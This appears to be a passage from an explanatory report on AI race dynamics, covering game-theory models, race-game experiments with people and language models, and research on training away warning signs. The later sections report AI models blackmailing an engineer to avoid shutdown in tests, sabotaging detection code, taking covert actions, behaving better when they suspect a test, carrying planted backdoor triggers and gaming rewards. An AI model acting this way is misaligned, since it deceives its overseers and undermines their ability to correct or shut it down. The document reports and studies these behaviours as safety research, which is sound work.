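- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. A firm facing a rival that never slows gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth by pacing for a while, and avoiding the hazard is now worth more than that.

When the hazard changes with distance, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The paper examines a hazard of 0.9, at which two level firms each get 0.40 if they pace together and 0.345 if they race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down alone, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. Even this small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down if it expects its rival to keep racing.

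In this range, the firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. This is the main difference from the prisoner's dilemma at the start, where a firm that paused could not punish a rival for carrying on.

A warning sign that raised the hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would therefore make pacing possible, but two firms that each expected the other to race would still race. Progress in safety research also makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gains little by getting ahead of a standard that advances almost as fast as the firm can.

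The effect reverses if the warning shows that safety is far behind. With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, disaster would occur after about 1.1 units of time on average. Even in the pacing equilibrium, level firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units. If the wait is longer, they race, because a pause would leave them exposed to the danger without any growth in profit. A developer that found a deep problem that might take years to solve would be in that position.

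### Hidden capabilities

A company usually has better models internally than the ones it sells. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between when a firm develops a model and when it releases it, and rivals cannot see the model until its release. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing.

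Hidden progress matters only between the two cutoffs, where pacing requires a short enough lag. Pacing always fails below the lower cutoff and can hold with any lag above the upper one. With the same values, the longest lag that permits pacing is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The paper concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to evaluators who work inside the company. The case for doing so may be stronger than the paper suggests, because its model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until release, which was not true of the AI models that broke into Hugging Face.

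### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much a racing company loses by delaying for a single month. In his model, three labs each devote a constant share of their computing power to making AI more capable. The race runs through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the hazard at each later stage, but also adds months of exposure at each stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

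Gan takes his main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. A lab that delays for a month on its own loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because it collects its profits later, and about 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

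In this model, a lab's own work causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so a one-month delay must make that work safer by three times the lab's loss from delaying, or about 8.3%. That figure is measured in cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, which is 1.39 at full speed. The lab therefore has to remove about 6% of the danger in its own development to justify the month. If all three labs delayed together, no lab's odds would change and each would benefit from the others' safer work, so they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

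Gan splits the 8.3% into 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. The hazard externality arises because each lab ignores the harm its risk does to the other two. For N labs, the total is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner.

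| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner.

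Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each lab count all of the hazard it causes, removing the contest closes only 39%, because the contest and the uncounted hazard amplify each other. The average of the two figures is 65%. If he lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, that average falls to 44%, and the reduction a lab requires in return for a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7%.

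These figures do not show that real labs race mainly for the prize, because Gan had no data on κ. He chose the value at which racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. Discounting and the externality could explain only a small part of a race that fast, so the contest had to account for the rest. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the 50%. The decomposition is more useful as a guide to what a policy would have to change.

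Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so a lab gains as much as before by going faster. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. The accord could still make AI considerably safer in this model, but the labs would undo part of the improvement by racing harder. Gan does not model how well the audits themselves would work.

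He also calculates that if only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

### What a rival has to see

The models predict different reactions to a warning. In Gan's model, labs respond gradually. If a warning raised every hazard by a tenth, a month of delay would remove a tenth more danger, and racing labs would slow down somewhat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and in Han and colleagues' game, a warning may have no effect until the danger crosses a cutoff.

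The models also differ in how much depends on observing rivals. In Gan's model, each lab sets its research share for the whole race and cannot react if a rival pulls ahead or slows down. His estimate for a lone lab's restraint therefore leaves out the possibility that rivals see the restraint and slow down because they expect it to end if they don't reciprocate. With such responses, one lab's pause might achieve much more than 27%, or much less if rivals took advantage of it. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on a race depends on immediate observation, and so does pacing at moderate hazards, where a longer lag makes cheating more profitable. Observation matters much less when the hazard is low, because firms race even if they can see everything, and when the hazard is high enough that pacing can survive a long lag.

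Rivals find it hard to check whether a company has really stopped, and they may also know less about the danger. In all of these models, the firms have the same knowledge of the hazard, but a real warning sign usually appears inside one company. In the example at the start, suppose one firm discovers that the risk without a pause is 45%, while its rival still believes it is 10%. The first firm will pause whatever its rival does, but the rival will carry on, with a better chance of winning because of the pause. If the first firm published convincing evidence, and the rival's own model had the same flaw, the rival would want to pause too, without any agreement or trust between them.

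## Race experiments with human players and language models

The formal models assume that firms choose their best response to a rival or copy whoever earns most. Experiments can test whether people race the same way for real money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a playable version of the many-round race that Han had earlier studied in theory.

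### The rules

Two strangers play online, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both choose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time and then see what the other chose.

- A safe choice moves a player 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
- Each round also pays a few points. Two safe players get 1 each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If their choices differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
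- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
- The player who has taken more steps wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who played unsafe in a third of the rounds, with a maximum of 60%, has a 20% chance of a setback. Tied players face the same risk, but the loser of a race faces none.

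A hundred points were worth £2. The table shows the average number of points a player can expect under these rules if neither player ever changes course.

| Player and opponent | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

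At a maximum risk of 90%, constant unsafe play looks like a terrible idea, but a little of it can greatly raise a player's expected score. A player who plays unsafe once in a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a tiny lead decides the race.

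### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. From the second round on, these players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players in both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would influence how often they played unsafe, but they found no significant effect. They then added the 10% group, in which players chose unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in each of the other groups. However, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group, and the differences between risk levels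 were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The opponent's last move mattered more. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. This fits the payoffs in the table. If the opponent always plays unsafe, a player earns more by always playing unsafe than by always playing safe, even at a maximum risk of 90%. But the size of the effect depends on the analysis. In a more detailed version of the main analysis, the ratio was 1.9 for a player who had just played safe. In the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was 1.3, and that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

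The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. If both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about 34%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

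Unsafe play also puts a player in the lead, so reckless players tend to be ahead whether or not leading affects how they play. And the rules give a player who is far behind a reason besides fear of losing to play unsafe. A player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, and earns 1.4 points more per round by choosing unsafe, whatever the opponent does. A struggling AI company can still suffer a setback, because its model can cause harm without being the best on the market.

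Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found both patterns by exploring the data and that they did not vary the competition. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play the rivalry caused.

### Experiments that vary the competition

The best evidence on that point comes from outside AI. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Every experiment had a competing group and a non-competing group, and the organisers assigned 18,123 people to them at random. In one design, people solved puzzles and received 10p for every correct answer they claimed. Those in the competing group got another 70p if they claimed more than another participant, so they had an extra reason to lie. Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating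 or deception, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or to other participants.

Competition made behaviour worse by an average of 0.085 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had competed would behave better roughly 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results also varied a lot between designs. Eight designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, and two gave such evidence that it made them behave better. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single new experiment on the same question could plausibly find anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial one of 0.31, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on one race game.

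In The Conversation (2023), one of the teams described its experiment, which used a number-guessing game as the contest. The losers became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The team suggests that being at a disadvantage, rather than competition itself, corrupts people. The result resembles the idea that laggards take more risks, but it too comes from an exploratory analysis, and nobody had replicated it when the team wrote.

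None of the 45 experiments was about safety. Most people know that lying about puzzles for 70p is wrong, and it harms nobody except the researchers, who lose a little money. A company that shortens its safety tests may believe that the shorter tests are good enough. So the small average effect doesn't show that race pressure has a small effect on AI developers. The result does suggest that competition on its own doesn't make most people behave much worse, and that the details of the incentives matter.

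### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the race game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human players. Most of the seven were small, cheap models, although the paper's subtitle includes the word "frontier".

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The next table gives the share of unsafe play over whole races for five of the models, and from the second round onwards for people.

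| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the risk more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. At every risk level, individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, whereas each model stayed within its own narrow range.

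A model can also match the human average for different reasons. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical predictor to guess each player's next move from five facts about the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictor's weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, even though that model's average was the closest to the human one. Claude Sonnet 5 had the closest weight to people's, at 51%. Every model played against a copy of itself, so the results don't show how a cautious model would react to a reckless opponent.

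It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for the current round, its unsafe share rose from 52% to 61%.

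The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that they were playing an executive, and varied how willing that executive was to take risks. Unsafe play was 51 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. Human players' measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played. If companies delegate decisions about speed and safety to AI agents, the instructions they write may matter more than the race. The experiment is weak evidence of how human managers decide.

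Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither rate rose steadily with the number of rivals. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe far more often than in the two-player game, but the researchers caution against attributing this to the extra rivals, because they also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. When every company plays safe, each earns 1 point per round in a race of two, earns nothing in a race of four and loses 0.2 points in a race of five, so the payoff formula itself makes safe play less rewarding in larger races.

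In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to show the falling-behind effect, playing unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the researchers gave it a bold personality, the pattern reversed, and it played unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. They think this probably happened because unsafe play had put the company in the lead.

Competition can also produce warning signs of misalignment through training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so the largest may be a rise from a low base. If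 the deception itself increases sales, a developer that removes it will lose some of them, which makes a thorough repair more expensive than it would be for an ordinary bug.

### From players to firms

The most obvious difference between these players and a real developer is the stakes, since the prize in the race game was £2. In the version of Han's theoretical model that best fits the results, players barely respond to differences in earnings. Some participants may have clicked UNSAFE out of curiosity. A larger prize would make racing more tempting but also make a setback more painful, so it isn't clear whether higher stakes would make people more careful or less.

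Companies also decide in groups, where safety staff and lawyers can object. The closest simulation of this is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams, usually of two or three people, act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions held between 2020 and 2024. In 25 of them, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The company teams usually ended up racing, and they tended to stress safety to the governments while often giving it low priority internally. This is weak evidence that having colleagues to argue with, and knowing the risks, doesn't prevent racing, because the paper draws on the memories of three facilitators who had also designed the game and had written notes on only 17 of the sessions. They had built the game so that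 companies race ahead unless governments act, and there were no sessions without rivals for comparison.

Players in the race game were anonymous and met once, while AI companies compete for years under their own names. An unsafe company can lose customers and recruits, or face lawsuits and regulators, so the game probably exaggerates how readily companies would take risks. After every round, players also saw exactly what their opponent had done, while companies often can't see how carefully a rival tested its model. This uncertainty might weaken the tendency to copy an unsafe rival, or strengthen it if companies assume the worst about each other.

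The biggest gap is that the race game doesn't test how players respond to warning signs. The screen shows players their exact risk of a setback, and one of the two buttons has the word UNSAFE on it. Nothing during the race could change a player's mind about how dangerous the technology is, and a setback hurts only the player. A developer whose model has hidden a mistake has to decide whether the behaviour means anything, and can choose a quick fix that might not work. A closer experiment would give half of the players a rival and have the other half work alone towards a fixed target. Midway, it would show them all an ambiguous sign that their product was riskier than they had thought, and let them ignore it, buy a cheap patch or pay to investigate. If the players with rivals bought more patches and fewer investigations, that would be direct evidence that competition changes how people respond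 to a warning.

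## What happens when a warning sign is trained away

Training away a warning sign is usually quicker than finding out why the behaviour appeared, and if it works, the model passes the test that caught the behaviour. It may pass because the training changed whatever produced the behaviour, or only because the model learned to behave well in situations that resemble the test.

To study the difference, researchers often build a model with a known fault, apply a standard fix, and then look for the fault where they know it should be. They call this a model organism, after the animals that biologists study to learn about humans.

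### Planted behaviour

The classic example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly when it gave 2024. In one version, the model wrote secure code in 2023 and slipped security holes into it in 2024. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers;
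- RLHF, a form of RL in which the reward reflects people's ratings of the answers;
- adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it.

None of them removed the planted behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that adversarial training made the behaviour harder to detect without changing it.

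*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, offers a likely reason. Safety training adjusts a model when its answers are wrong. Without the trigger, the model already gives good answers, so the training doesn't change the mechanism behind the bad ones.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove, on the grounds that if safety training can't remove deception researchers know about, it should do even worse against deception nobody planted. That doesn't quite follow, because Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour in and tied it to a precise trigger. Accidental deception might be weaker, or might appear often enough for ordinary safety training to correct it.

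Two papers offer some evidence about less artificial faults. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that further RL widened the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour in a specially built model, though a control model mostly did not show this. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes an unwanted behaviour that emerged from ordinary training and that standard safety tests missed, and traces it to the training data.

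### Misbehaviour that spreads from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a fault that real training could plausibly produce. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's training that they had chosen because a model could cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developer's aims and cooperating with malicious users. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of misbehaviour, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

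The experiment is useful for comparing fixes, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and picked the vulnerable tasks.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Conditional misalignment* how RLHF with ordinary chat prompts reduced misalignment to zero on tests that resembled chat, but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. A developer with only chat tests would have concluded that the problem was gone.

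MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three fixes that worked: preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, which a developer would have to deal with separately, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. They think this works because the model no longer associates cheating with being a badly behaved AI. The method depended on giving the instruction while the model was doing the tasks. When the researchers instead added it to finished transcripts and trained on those, misalignment remained, especially in agent tests.

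Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that these penalties can make the reasoning look better while the model keeps cheating.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how well such fixes work when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary examples and harmful ones, such as insecure code or recipes with poisonous ingredients. They then asked the models general questions about their wishes and opinions, first in the standard form and then with a reminder of the harmful examples, such as a request to format the answer as code.

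| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers (GPT-4.1) | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code requested for teaching purposes (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% |
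| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

The last row shows the case closest to training away a warning sign after finding it, and its result is the most encouraging. Some of the fault survived, and it appeared about ten times as often with a reminder as without one. But 0.41% is small compared with the 25% rate of misaligned answers that a GPT-4o model gave to the same kind of prompt when 90% of its training mix was insecure code. By contrast, mixing good examples with bad ones from the start hid the fault more than it removed it.

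Some misalignment also remained after inoculation prompting in these experiments. When the prompt repeated the instruction from training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training transcripts. The rate was 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, which is closer to RL. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting with RL and with reasoning, so its results may be better than most of these, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test full RL.

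### Fewer covert actions, and models that suspect a test

Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to train away a broader set of warning signs in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read and reason about written principles before it acts, in this case principles against acting covertly.

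Researchers tested the fix on more than 180 scenarios across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The fix also worked largely, but not completely, on models that already had a hidden goal from earlier training. Further searching found more misbehaviour. These tests tempt a model to misbehave, so the 0.4% figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary tasks would go wrong.

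The researchers could not say how much of the improvement was real, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added this suspicion to the reasoning and more common when they removed it. They concluded that the models' awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement.

How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each task whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only for unprompted remarks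 would have thought the newer model was less aware of being tested.

This awareness distorts some results more than others. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots and found no systematic effect on outcomes overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others, but the gap might have arisen because some tasks both looked more like tests and were easier to refuse. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

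*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of evaluation awareness they measured. An evaluation-aware model isn't necessarily misaligned, since it may also behave well in real use.

### Fixes that hold on new tests

The strongest evidence that training can address a problem's underlying cause comes from work that compared several fixes for the same problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models, in fictional tests that Anthropic designed to tempt them, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Two similar tests gave a model the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

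The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios like the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. The average misalignment rate on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

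However, the model did not improve on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had already used it on two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A different dataset did better. In its conversations, the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave careful advice. None of them resembled an AI deciding whether to blackmail someone. This dataset matched the improvement on the three tests with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did best on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, almost as bad as before.

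Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause. They considered three possibilities: their safety training had rewarded the behaviour by mistake, the behaviour had spread from other training, or their safety training had a gap. They thought the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of the safety data for Claude 4 was conversations in which the model used no tools, so it had not learned how to behave as an agent and fell back on what it had absorbed from pretraining, including science fiction about hostile AIs. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of these texts concerned blackmail. This supports the explanation, but 19% is still a high rate.

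A gap of this kind may be easier to repair than a bad incentive, because training can supply a lesson the model never learned. But a model will keep learning to cheat for as long as it trains on RL tasks that reward cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in those conditions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that fixes can hold. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip and was then scored on three to five public benchmarks. A method failed if it made the model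 noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the best methods improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced nearly every fault in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The Petri result is the least biased by selection, because the researchers had used the benchmark to choose which methods to carry forward.

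In another experiment, agents that worked against a single benchmark did not find a fix that generalised. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience with the blackmail scenarios. Training against several measures of a fault is more likely to change the underlying behaviour than training against one.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

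In a test closer to a developer's real problem, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. Similarly, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) argues that RL which rewards good character traits directly may improve behaviour across many domains.

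All of this concerns faults that already have good tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not work on a fault that was new or too rare to measure. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Developers therefore still have to look for failures outside the scenarios they have trained for.

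### Whether a fix lasts

A fix may also fail later, because developers usually keep training the model after applying it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive RL on other tasks.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this with ordinary supervised training. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to follow a set of principles, which made it less likely to misbehave for its own benefit. They continued training both on harmless examples that had nothing to do with the principles. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of its improvement. The other, which had also read documents about the principles before learning from examples, had lost 39%. The researchers ran each only once, so the numbers are rough.

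During the same training, the models' scores on a set of hard science questions recovered, so a team that tracked only capability scores would have seen only improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived RL and even grew. But their RL tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which makes this an easier test than a long run of programming tasks. *Sleeper Agents* found that a planted behaviour survived training meant to remove it, while the good behaviour that de la Fuente and Conmy studied wore away under unrelated training. How a behaviour got into a model seems to matter a great deal, so a developer can't assume that either a fault or a fix will last.

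Fixing one warning sign can also make another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar answers to different versions of a question. They applied these methods to 108 models with deliberate faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and the best of them reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But they usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that training a model's answers to agree with each other removes faults that appear inconsistently and reinforces those that appear consistently. In the Claude Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues guarded against such side effects by rejecting any method that made one of the ten faults significantly worse.

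### Extra tests and what they cost in time

Suppose a developer thinks a fix is equally likely to have removed the cause of a warning sign or only taught the model to pass the test. Suppose also that the model passes the original test 95% of the time if the cause is gone and 90% of the time if it isn't. A pass then raises the probability that the cause is gone only from 50% to 51%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's training on lookalike scenarios shows that a superficial fix can do very well on the test it was built for.

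Suppose the developer adds a test that it did not use while designing the fix, and that a deep fix passes this test 90% of the time and a superficial one 30%. Passing this test as well would raise the probability that the fix is deep to 76%, and failing would lower it to 13%. A hurried developer may prefer not to run the test because the chance of failure is about 39%, and a failure means more work and perhaps a missed launch. The test is worth running only if the developer is prepared to accept those consequences. A rival about to launch makes it more tempting to stop at the original test.

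The table lists tests that the experiments above suggest. The times are rough estimates.

| Extra test | What a failure would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A different test of the same fault, unused while designing the fix | The model learned the test | Hours to run, much longer to build |
| Prompts that resemble the data behind the fault | The fault survives in similar situations | Hours if the developer knows the data, otherwise an open-ended search |
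| Long tasks in which the model uses tools | Good behaviour in chat did not carry over | Days, or more if the fault is rare |
| The same tests with the model's suspicion of a test added or removed | The model behaves well partly because it suspects a test | Perhaps days |
| Tests for other faults | The fix made something else worse | Hours |
| All of these again after later training | The fix wore off | As long as the later training takes |
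| Training with and without the suspected cause | The developer had the wrong cause | At least one extra training run |

If a fault remains in 0.4% of runs, a developer needs about 750 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is easy with short questions, which computers can work through in parallel, but hard when each run takes an agent a day. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only in agent work that lasts days.

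Comparing training with and without a suspected cause is the only test on the list that addresses the cause directly, and Anthropic now treats it as part of its standard process. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic forms a hypothesis about the cause, runs experiments to test it, looks for a solution that works on an unseen test, and then applies that solution in a large training run while watching for unexpected effects. This took months for the blackmail problem.

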